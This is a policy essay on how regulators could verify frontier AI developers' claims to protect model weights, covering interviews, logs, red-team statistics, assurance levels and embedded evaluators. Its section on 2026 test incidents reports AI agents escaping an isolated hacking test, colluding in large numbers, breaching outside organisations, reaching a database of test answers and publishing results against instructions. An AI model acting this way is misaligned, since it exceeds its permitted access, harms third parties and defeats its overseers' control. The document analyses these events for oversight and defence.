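An examiner should use SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates because they can save work. From the full SOC 2 report and the ISO scope statement, the examiner can identify which SL3 measures another auditor has tested, on which systems and how recently, and then spend the time on the rest. A developer that offers the ISO certificate but is slow to produce the scope statement may be hiding how little the certificate covers.

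### Interviewing staff

Staff can explain what happens when the approval system breaks overnight and a training run is about to fail. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claims. They focus mainly on agreements between countries, but say many of their methods would also work for regulating companies.

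An interview proves only what someone believes or is willing to say. The evidence is much stronger if two people in different teams describe the same incident in the same way without having prepared together. A demonstration is better still. For example, the examiner can ask an engineer to try to open the weight store from their own laptop.

The company can influence the result by choosing whom the examiner meets. Suppose one engineer in ten knows of a routine way around the approval system. If the examiner chose fifteen engineers at random, there would be about a 79 per cent chance of including at least one who knows, though that person would still have to mention it. If the head of security chose the fifteen, the group might include none, and all of them could truthfully say they knew of no way around the system. The examiner should therefore pick names from the access logs, and a refusal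 to let those people talk would also be informative.

One weakness of OpenAI's current arrangement for outside assessors is that the company controls whom they can talk to freely. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's assessors may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to meet other employees and request official statements about things they learn informally.

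A company has good reasons to keep some secrets from visitors, but an engineer is less likely to report a dangerous shortcut if the company has to join the conversation first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

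### Inspecting live settings and logs

A live setting is the best evidence that a control exists today. The examiner can watch an administrator open the configuration or, better, inspect it independently through a read-only account. For the SL3 claim, the most important settings are for egress, access to weights and key release.

A developer that knows a visit is coming might tighten a setting beforehand and relax it afterwards because it slows people's work. It could also demonstrate a test system with better settings than the systems in daily use. The change history would reveal the temporary fix, and choosing machines at random during the visit would make it harder to substitute a test system.

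A log proves that the logging system recorded an event. To test whether it records all such events, the examiner can have someone copy a harmless file from the weight store and then check for a log entry. If there is none, a year of clean logs is very weak evidence that nobody copied the weights.

Security controls can fail in combination even when each one works on its own. For example, the approval system may reject every request from an unapproved person, and the restricted interface may have no command for copying weights, but an account used to repair the interface might bypass approval. The team responsible for each control would still truthfully report that it works. The examiner should therefore trace one route from an employee's login to the weights and then out of the building, checking who could change each control along the way.

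Developers will refuse some of an auditor's requests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count a refusal against the company if it lacks adequate justification, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, a company could improve its result by showing auditors less.

### What ten failed break-ins prove

The developer can also hire a team to attack its systems, and suppose that ten attempts to reach the weights all fail. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding and they are independent, the chance that all ten fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, the examiner sets this equal to 0.05:

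*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The true success rate could therefore be as high as 26 per cent. At that rate, an attacker as good as the testers would have about a 78 per cent chance of getting in at least once in five attempts. A developer would need far more failed attempts by testers to support a stronger claim.

| Independent attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
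| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Nobody is likely to pay for 299 serious attempts on one system. It is also hard to make the attempts independent, because ten attempts by the same people with the same ideas may provide little more evidence than one. If the developer repairs a weakness after each attempt, as it should, the ten attempts also test ten slightly different systems.

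A test shows only how well a system resists attackers no more capable than the testers. To test an SL3 claim, the testers need the skill, money and time that RAND assumes for crime syndicates and industrial spies. Some attempts should start from an ordinary employee's account, because SL3 has to stop disgruntled employees. Even if every attempt failed, that would be almost no evidence that the system could stop a state, which can spend years on an operation and use undisclosed software flaws. Testers also can't legally threaten an engineer's family or bribe a supplier.

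A company can most easily mislead an examiner through the rules of the test. It might forbid the testers to approach staff, attack the cloud provider's systems or work at weekends, and then announce that an independent team failed to get in. The examiner should read those rules and ask the testers what they wanted to try but could not. How far each attempt got also matters, because ten failed attempts are more worrying if they reached the last barrier than if they stopped at the first, especially if nobody noticed them.

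A successful break-in is much easier to interpret than a failed one. If a team no more capable than a crime syndicate copies the weights even once, the developer's claim that it can keep out such a group is wrong, at least until the developer closes that route and tests it again.

The experts who advised Gekker and colleagues ranked specifications for this kind of top-level testing second in cost-effectiveness among all their priorities. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from the recommendation. RAND gave its reviewers that disclosure and asked them to look for bias. A specification still seems needed, because without one, two companies can both report "ten failed attempts" after very different tests.

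### How quickly a finding goes out of date

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading "within days or weeks". For example, an examiner might conclude in March that a developer's security claim is true. In April, the developer might rent a new data centre, give 200 more agents access to its code and raise the limit on outgoing data for a product launch.

Suppose a developer makes 40 security-related changes a month and each has a 1 per cent chance of undermining the examiner's conclusion. The chance that the conclusion still holds is about 67 per cent after one month (0.99⁴⁰) and about 9 per cent after six.

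Brundage and colleagues suggest that every finding should list the assumptions behind it, and should lapse or be downgraded when one of them stops being true. They would review slow-moving matters, such as who makes security decisions, once or twice a year. A new training run, a release or an incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor settings that can change daily. For the SL3 claim, a new cloud provider, a new storage location for the weights or a change in who controls the keys should trigger a review.

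Deciding which changes matter is the hard part, and Brundage and colleagues accept that the field has no consensus on this. If the developer decides, it may call a change "minor" and keep quoting the March result, with the correct date in small print. The examiner can check a random sample of the changes labelled minor.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The confidence an examination gives depends on how much the examiner could see and how long they had. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this. An AAL measures confidence in an audit, whereas RAND's SL measures the strength of a defence, so an AAL-2 audit could give moderate confidence that a developer is only at SL1.

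| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; an API, some documents and interviews | There are no glaring problems in the system examined | Practice may differ from the documents, because the auditor mostly relies on the company's statements |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal records, sample logs and interviews across the company | In the areas sampled, the company does what it says | Problems elsewhere, or a lasting effort to conceal something |
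| AAL-3, high | Years; authority to examine any system, process or decision | The finding is very likely true, and most concealment would have come to light | Tampered monitoring, several parties colluding, or altered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks of the hardware | The finding holds even if a well-funded company is trying to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

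The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Its rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. These sums are small compared with the cost of training a model, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. The methods still missing include reliable ways to account for all of a company's computing, so that an auditor could rule out a hidden training run.

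The six steps described here would amount to roughly AAL-2 if the examiner had several months. AAL-2 assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. That isn't enough in a security examination, because an intruder may be deceiving an honest company, for example by altering logs that the company then hands over in good faith. Even AAL-3 doesn't fully solve this, since it assumes that the monitoring works.

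### Audits and pilots since January 2026

Brundage and colleagues counted METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. Outsiders have since had more access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The result supports testing live systems, since reading the design documents would probably not have revealed all of these vulnerabilities. But a three-week test by one person, covering only some of the monitoring systems, is limited evidence about Anthropic's security as a whole.

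Two later METR reviews of the same Anthropic report show what wider access adds. Jurkovic and colleagues had access only to the report. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, Anthropic also shared extensive private data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact private information, but METR could tell readers if its findings depended on what was missing, which helps readers a great deal and burdens the company very little.

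On 15 October, Anthropic announced continuing access for METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model architecture. The continuing access resembles AAL-3 in one respect, but an AAL-3 auditor could examine anything in the company.

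OpenAI followed in November, signing agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their tasks include checking whether models covertly work against their developers, analysing models during training and looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

These projects mainly concern how models behave and how companies oversee them. As publicly described, none was designed to find out whether a thief could copy the weights. Charnock and colleagues say embedded assessors could examine weight protection later. For now, the pilots give regulators evidence that outsiders can work inside a frontier developer, but they do not test the SL3 claim.

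### How an examination adds to the attack surface

An examiner needs accounts, and each account gives attackers another way in. OpenAI's assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on their task. Six extra people with ordinary permissions add little risk at a company with thousands of employees. But an examiner who traces a route from login to weights adds more, because they need to see across compartments that separate most employees.

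The examiner's notes and copies give attackers a second target, often held by an organisation with weaker security than the developer's. A firm that examines five developers would hold secrets from all of them. The final report may be the most useful thing to steal, because it lists weaknesses that experts have confirmed and the developer may not yet have fixed.

One remedy is for examiners to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and leave it there. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work allows stronger physical controls than remote access. They suggest supervising examiners, keeping them away from unrelated work, vetting them and setting a waiting period before they can join a competitor. But reading on site takes longer, and examiners can't easily get a colleague's second opinion on a document they have to leave behind. Supervision may also make employees less willing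 to talk.

Examiners can split the work so that one team sees the key server, another the network and a third the staff files. Brundage and colleagues point to company takeovers, where "clean teams" see a rival's confidential data but stay out of decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. The drawback is that every team may miss a weakness created by two systems together. A lead examiner who sees every team's findings can look for such weaknesses, but that access makes the lead examiner the most valuable target for an attacker.

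A controlled environment lets the examiner run tests on secret material without taking it away. It should also hide the tests from the developer, which could otherwise prepare for them. OpenMined, which develops software for this purpose, has tried this with Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute on NVIDIA hardware, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Such environments rely on confidential computing and attestation, so they share the hardware weaknesses already described. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing chips were secure enough to withstand attacks by well-resourced states.

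Other precautions are simpler. Examiners' accounts can expire on the last day of the visit, and the developer can log what those accounts do. The developer can keep the list of weaknesses on its premises until it has fixed the worst ones, while the regulator holds a summary giving the number and severity of the weaknesses. The examiner should keep a hash of the full list, so that nobody can shorten it later without being detected.

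### The 2026 test incidents

Developers' own tests also need examining. To measure how well a model can hack, developers give it tools and a target, often after removing its safeguards. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from such a test. Transformer reported that they included versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, as well as a more capable unreleased model. It also reported that the database they reached contained answers to the test.

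In August, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, its investigation with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them, more than to steal the answers. Either way, the barriers OpenAI set up for the test didn't withstand the hacking ability it was measuring.

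OpenAI also disclosed in July that an unreleased model had posted test results publicly on GitHub despite instructions to keep them private. OpenAI withdrew the model, and one of its researchers said the company put it back into internal use after improving the safeguards. Transformer reported that the disclosure came at least ten weeks after the incident. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

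Anthropic then announced that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during security tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes this to misconfigured tests that dated back to April, about three months before the disclosure. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Indian Express reported that both companies told the European Commission about their incidents before making them public.

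These incidents were not thefts of weights, so they don't disprove an SL3 claim. They do show why the claim should cover test environments, which may hold an unreleased model without safeguards and sit outside the carefully guarded systems that customers use. A developer could leave them out by saying, plausibly, that they are "not production". The examiner should find out who checked each environment's isolation, what it can connect to and who is alerted if something gets out. One check is to place a harmless program inside that tries to contact an address the examiner controls. The developer should both block the attempt and notice it. If a contractor runs the testing, its systems need the same check.

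The investigation at OpenAI also shows how much evidence can be unavailable after an incident. METR and Redwood had six days on site. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators couldn't question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A regulator can avoid some of these problems by agreeing in advance which logs the developer will preserve and who may read them on the first day.

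## Who has the skill and authority to do the examining

A security examiner spends more time on keys, accounts, network limits and repair records than on how a model learns. Banks, cloud companies and armed forces also employ people who can check those, though few of them have worked on a large cluster of AI chips. A common objection is that no public body could audit frontier developers because the people who understand the technology work for the companies. This is partly true. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them.

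### Four shortages behind one complaint

"Regulators lack the capacity" can mean that an agency has too few skilled people, no legal right to see the evidence, no access to classified information about what attackers can do, or no agreed standard to judge by. A bigger budget would pay for more staff, but it wouldn't give them the right to inspect a developer's key log.

| Body | Skilled people | Legal access | Classified knowledge of attackers | Standard to apply |
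| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 across all its tasks, plus outside experts | Strong for models, less clear for buildings and staff | Whatever member states share | Each company's own Security Goal |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Specialist evaluators, reportedly idle for part of 2026 | Only if the developer agrees | Available through US intelligence agencies | Drafts from NIST, its parent agency |
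| UK AI Security Institute | Specialists who had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025 | Only if the developer agrees | Available through British intelligence | None that binds a developer |
| California's emergency office and attorney general | Mainly emergency planners and lawyers | Incident reports, confidential summaries and lawsuits | No direct source | Each company's own framework |
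| New York's Department of Financial Services | Examiners who already check banks' cybersecurity | Incident reports and published frameworks | No direct source | Each company's own framework |
| Illinois | Private auditors, from 2028 | An annual audit | No direct source | A duty to protect weights, with no set level |

The British institute is the best evidence that a government can hire the right people. Its budget was about £66 million a year in 2025, and its researchers helped run the 250-document poisoning study. It can also ask for help from GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, which has a branch that advises companies on cyber defence. But the institute can't compel a developer to let it see where the developer stores its weights.

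The AI Office has more authority than security expertise. It can demand documents and evaluate models, and the AI Act lets it appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. It also has a lead scientific adviser and a scientific panel of 60 experts, who can formally alert it to a dangerous model. The office therefore has access to expertise, but the panel members are advisers with other jobs, not inspectors, and someone who can judge whether a model is deceptive may not be able to tell whether a key server is properly configured. The EU also has no signals-intelligence agency of its own.

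CAISI's recent trouble had little to do with a lack of talent. *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 Hyperdimensional essay by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, says the government hired someone with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run the centre, then fired them within days. The remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the spring and could not talk to other agencies. Ball also says the administration lacks technical experts, but in this case it had found one, and higher pay would not have kept that person in the job.

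None of these bodies has an agreed standard for how well a frontier developer must protect its weights, code and data. Even an agency with excellent staff and full access could still disagree with a developer about what counts as adequate protection.

Bank regulators have shown that examiners can be given a written method without a new law. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, published a guide to examining how banks use AI. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, the guide covers 16 topics and creates no new requirements. It leaves examiners to judge each bank by its size and risks. With a similar guide for frontier developers, examiners would at least ask the same questions, even if they disagreed about the answers.

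### What the intelligence agencies can add

Operations by the most capable states rarely become public, so an examiner who knows only the published cases may be checking for the wrong attacks. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, knows far more about these operations than such an examiner would.

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which brings the NSA into the review of new models. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and classified tests of hacking ability decide which models qualify. Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* notes that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. The review assesses how well a model can attack other people's systems, but not whether the developer can stop someone from stealing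 a copy of the model.

*After Mythos*, a paper from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that the NSA extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers and the data centres that hold their weights, so that it can help them detect threats. This is closer to what an examiner needs, but it would be voluntary too. It might also be awkward, because the NSA breaks into systems as well as defending them. If it found a flaw in a widely used chip, it might prefer to keep the flaw secret for use in its own operations.

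Secrecy makes the missing standard harder to fix. The White House discussed its review framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't plan to publish it, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework contains a good standard or none. Semafor's columnist suspects there is not much to hide yet, and Ball wrote in June that the administration itself did not seem to know which safety standards would satisfy it.

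*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points to a way that security requirements could be public while the intelligence behind them stays classified. For decades, the US government published the key lengths that triggered export controls on encryption but kept its assessment methods classified. Similarly, if an intelligence agency knew that a foreign state was altering the management controllers in servers, it could require developers to check the firmware of every controller each month. The agency would not have to explain how it knew, and the examiner checking compliance would not need a clearance.

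The government can also restrict a model without being able to examine its developer. De Mooy reports that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. The power to do that gives an agency great influence over a developer, but the order didn't let anyone see Anthropic's logs.

### How many examiners it would take

Suppose a thorough examination takes six people four months, or two person-years. If each person costs $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, the examination costs $1 million, which matches the lower estimate by Brundage and colleagues for an AAL-2 audit. Examining five developers once a year would take ten full-time people. Keeping four examiners at each developer all year, plus ten shared specialists, would take 30 people and cost $15 million a year.

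That is about a fifth of what OpenAI reportedly spent on training GPT-4, so a government could easily afford it. But the ordinary US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, far less than a frontier developer can offer a senior security engineer. An agency would need special permission to pay more. It would also need to replace people quickly, because losing three specialists out of 30 could leave nobody who understands, say, accelerator firmware.

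Congress has not decided who should employ the examiners. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that leading proposals include continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, but with no consensus on what a final law would contain. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and want stronger rules, but Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

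### Government specialists

A government agency could combine legal powers, classified knowledge and skilled staff, and it would not depend on a developer for its income. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that senators were discussing a smaller step in September, a bill that would let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products.

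CAISI's experience is a stronger argument against this than the pay gap is. If officials can dismiss the head of an agency within days and stop its staff from working, developers and the public may reasonably doubt that its findings are independent. A law could give the agency's head a fixed term and make the examinations compulsory, so that stopping them would require Congress to act. That would help but wouldn't prevent a hostile administration from leaving posts empty.

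The British institute shows that a specialist body inside government can keep working and recruiting, but it has done so without regulatory powers. Developers may be less open with an institute that can fine them. Separating the technical examiners from the officials who decide on penalties might preserve some of that openness, as long as everyone understands that the examiners will report what they find.

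### Private auditors under a public overseer

In the second arrangement, private firms do the examining and a public body decides which firms are good enough. Its main advantage is speed, because a firm can hire at market rates and work in several countries. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects accounting firms and can punish them for bad audits. The AI version would be a non-profit that could withdraw a firm's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval.

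Under the Frontier Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, a new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter critical of parts of the bill, describes how the bill would work. A large developer would publish a framework that covers the security of its weights, and an auditor would check each year whether the company followed it. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough.

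That second judgement matters more for security, because a developer that promises weak protection and delivers it would pass the annual audit. Only the licensed organisation could say that following the framework still leaves the weights too easy to steal.

The main objection is that the developer pays the auditor. An auditor with five clients of equal size loses a fifth of its income if one leaves, and a client is more likely to leave after a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues want companies to disclose financial ties, and want standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. For example, every developer could pay a levy to the public overseer, which would then choose and pay the auditor. A developer could still complain about a report it disliked, but could not move its money to another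 auditor.

Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who co-chairs House work on AI, has said that private audits alone are not enough and wants a government agency to review the most advanced models. The newsletter raises a different problem, that a handful of licensed firms could become a bottleneck for everyone else. To address this, the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to check each year whether the market has enough assessors and whether they are independent. These checks would reveal a shortage but do little to fix it.

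Accreditation by specialty could help more. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiered certificates with separate endorsements. They would also let several firms combine their skills on one audit. A small company that knows only hardware could then check attestation and firmware without claiming to be able to assess training data. A public register could list each firm's endorsements, the developers it has examined, the assurance level of each audit and the share of its income from each client. A regulator could then see if a firm certified only to test interfaces had approved an entire data centre.

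In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a variation in which AI companies would fund a standards body under government oversight, like the one that polices US stockbrokers. Independent members would hold a majority on its board. TechCentral reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea. But the body would test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, in the weeks before release. It would need a broader remit and different specialists to examine whether companies can protect their weights.

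### Examiners stationed inside the company

A third approach is for examiners to work at the developer all year instead of making periodic visits. They would see changes such as a new cloud contract or a raised egress limit as they happened, and could keep their findings up to date.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short, unsigned policy proposal, would put teams of federal examiners inside the companies that build the most advanced models. It cites as precedents the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants, and the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in weapons factories. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would check whether the safeguards match each model's risk and protect the model from theft. Federal agencies would first agree on a scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards for each level, and publish it within six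 months. The proposal would supply both the missing standard and the legal access. It doesn't specify the number of examiners, their pay or where the government would find them.

Some developers have begun admitting outside evaluators voluntarily. On 12 September 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic was committing to embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI soon afterwards. Anthropic has since admitted METR, and OpenAI has admitted four organisations under tighter limits. According to Charnock and colleagues, the heads of xAI and Microsoft had also expressed general support by September, though that is not a commitment to admit evaluators.

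Amodei believes that good practice at one company puts pressure on the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he lists the voluntary steps Anthropic has taken. As Mowshowitz recounts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and those companies often become interested in the practice. OpenAI's pledge, made so soon after Anthropic's, fits this account. Mowshowitz objects that such competition spreads whatever the leader does, and he considers Anthropic's standard woefully inadequate. His objection has some merit when applied to theft, since the current assessments at both companies mostly don't cover the security of weights, and a third company that copied them would have the same gap.

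Charnock and colleagues suggest terms that would make these visits harder to ignore. Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer should explain any refusal. Evaluators should also publish a detailed report at least every three months. If the company doesn't fix a serious problem, they should take it to the board and eventually to a government body. By that timetable, METR's first report from inside Anthropic would be due in mid-January 2027.

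Companies can still withdraw a pledge, as Amodei seems to accept. On 30 November he proposed a law that would require developers to give evaluators access like an employee's, and would have government agencies or licensed outsiders carry out mandatory tests. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) ("Anthropic's chief proposes limits on model training"), he argued that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments could be enough to endanger the public.

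### What a resident nuclear inspector can do

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing inspectors at power plants in 1978 and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident the following year. It has generally kept at least two at each site, which makes more than 100 resident inspectors across about 54 sites. Specialists from regional offices also visit to examine particular systems.

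The federal rule behind this, which Charnock and colleagues cite as a precedent, has long given inspectors the same immediate access as regular plant employees. The plant's staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The rule also suggests 250 square feet of office space for inspectors. Inspectors normally stay at a site for at most seven years, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

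Most of these practices would transfer to an AI developer. A rule against advance warning would prevent staff from tightening a setting just before the examiner looked at it. Rotating examiners would matter even more than at a power plant, because an AI company might offer an examiner several times their current salary. With visiting specialists, each team wouldn't need its own experts on chips, data and staff vetting.

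The comparison is weaker in other respects. A nuclear inspector checks the plant against a licence and detailed technical limits, while an examiner at an AI developer would have only a framework the company wrote. A reactor's design changes slowly and its fuel stays on the site, whereas a developer may copy new weights to several clouds in an afternoon. If five developers each used ten important data centres, placing two examiners in every one would take 100 people, about as many as the whole nuclear programme. It would make more sense to station examiners at each developer's offices, with access to its central logs, and send specialists to the data centres without notice.

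An inspector's presence also doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner layer. Inspectors had been stationed there for years. Copying a file doesn't leave a visible hole as the acid did, so resident examiners at an AI developer would have to test whether its staff can detect a theft, not just watch them work.

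### Disclosure that the state checks

The fourth arrangement, in which the state checks what companies disclose, needs the fewest new institutions, and a state can start collecting evidence this way long before it has trained 30 inspectors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) first set out this "trust but verify" approach, which California adopted in SB 53. The Carnegie report on the law argues that officials who know little about a fast-changing technology should start by gathering evidence, to avoid locking in rules that turn out to be useless.

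Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Those sources are particularly weak for security, because a journalist can test a chatbot's filters but can't see who approved access to the weights.

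Changes to the bill also made tips less likely. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors are often the people who would know about a problem, as in the 2026 misuse of Anthropic's models, which came to light through an outside tip. A worker at a data-labelling vendor who warned the state would have no protection under this law.

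The legislators also moved companies' risk assessments for internal models out of public view. Summaries go in confidence to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. This is reasonable if someone there can read them critically. The office has begun to recruit, and Michael Chen, a contributor to the Carnegie report, now works there. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, developers must also tell the office within 24 hours about any critical incident that poses an imminent threat to the public.

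The Carnegie report accepts that California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate what companies tell it, and calls the law a first step. The state could build on the law by requiring an independent audit, as Illinois will from 2028, and having the auditor attach the key logs, test results and lists of exceptions behind each published claim. New York might have a head start, because its Department of Financial Services already has staff who examine banks' defences against hackers.

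Several proposals combine these four arrangements. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a plan that Senator Maria Cantwell published in October 2026. NIST would write the standards, government and independent experts would test models continuously, and separate audits would check that developers meet the safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for stronger public institutions that run evaluations themselves and support independent ones. The sensible division is for a public agency to hold the legal powers and classified knowledge, and to employ enough specialists to recognise a bad audit. Private firms could do most of the work.

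### Independence in a small field

Any of these arrangements would draw on the same few hundred people, many of whom already have ties to the companies they would examine. Dan Lahav, the chief executive of the security company Irregular, co-wrote RAND's report on model weights, according to Irregular's page *Securing AI Model Weights*. If regulators adopted RAND's scale, developers would need someone to test them against it. Irregular sells such tests, has worked with Anthropic, and would be an obvious choice.

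This gives such a company conflicting incentives. A stricter standard would bring testers more business, but a tester that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient with them. An outsider can't tell which incentive is stronger, or whether either has had any effect. RAND's list of 38 attack vectors may well be better because someone who attacks AI systems for a living helped write it.

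People also move between the institutions. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-wrote the California report that introduced "trust but verify" and the Carnegie report on how to implement it, and has since joined Anthropic, which the law covers. Ball, who served on the Carnegie report's advisory group, moved to OpenAI. He also contributed to the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues, as did staff from Apollo, METR and Transluce, three of the four groups that OpenAI later chose as assessors. Four of the eight people who wrote the case for embedded assessments with Charnock had also contributed to that proposal.

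Few people know the subject, and people who work on one report often work on the next. Ten papers in favour of outside audits are therefore not ten independent opinions, and all ten could contain an error that would be obvious to a bank examiner or a nuclear inspector. This doesn't suggest that anyone slanted their work.

A ban on anyone with ties to the industry would solve this but exclude most of the experts. If 150 of 200 qualified people had worked for or been paid by a frontier developer in the past two years, a general ban would leave 50. If no single developer had employed or paid more than 40 of them, a rule that people may not examine a company they have recently worked for would leave at least 160 for each examination. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods both before and after an examination, which would also stop an examiner from going straight to a job at a company they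 had just assessed.

Former employees of a rival bring a different conflict of interest, since they might be too harsh or learn something useful to their old employer. Including at least one team member from outside AI and another employed by the agency can limit this. The people who write the standard should also not be the only ones who decide whether a developer meets it. If the agency published its criteria and kept the evidence from each examination, a second, independent team could repeat part of the work and see whether it reached the same answer.
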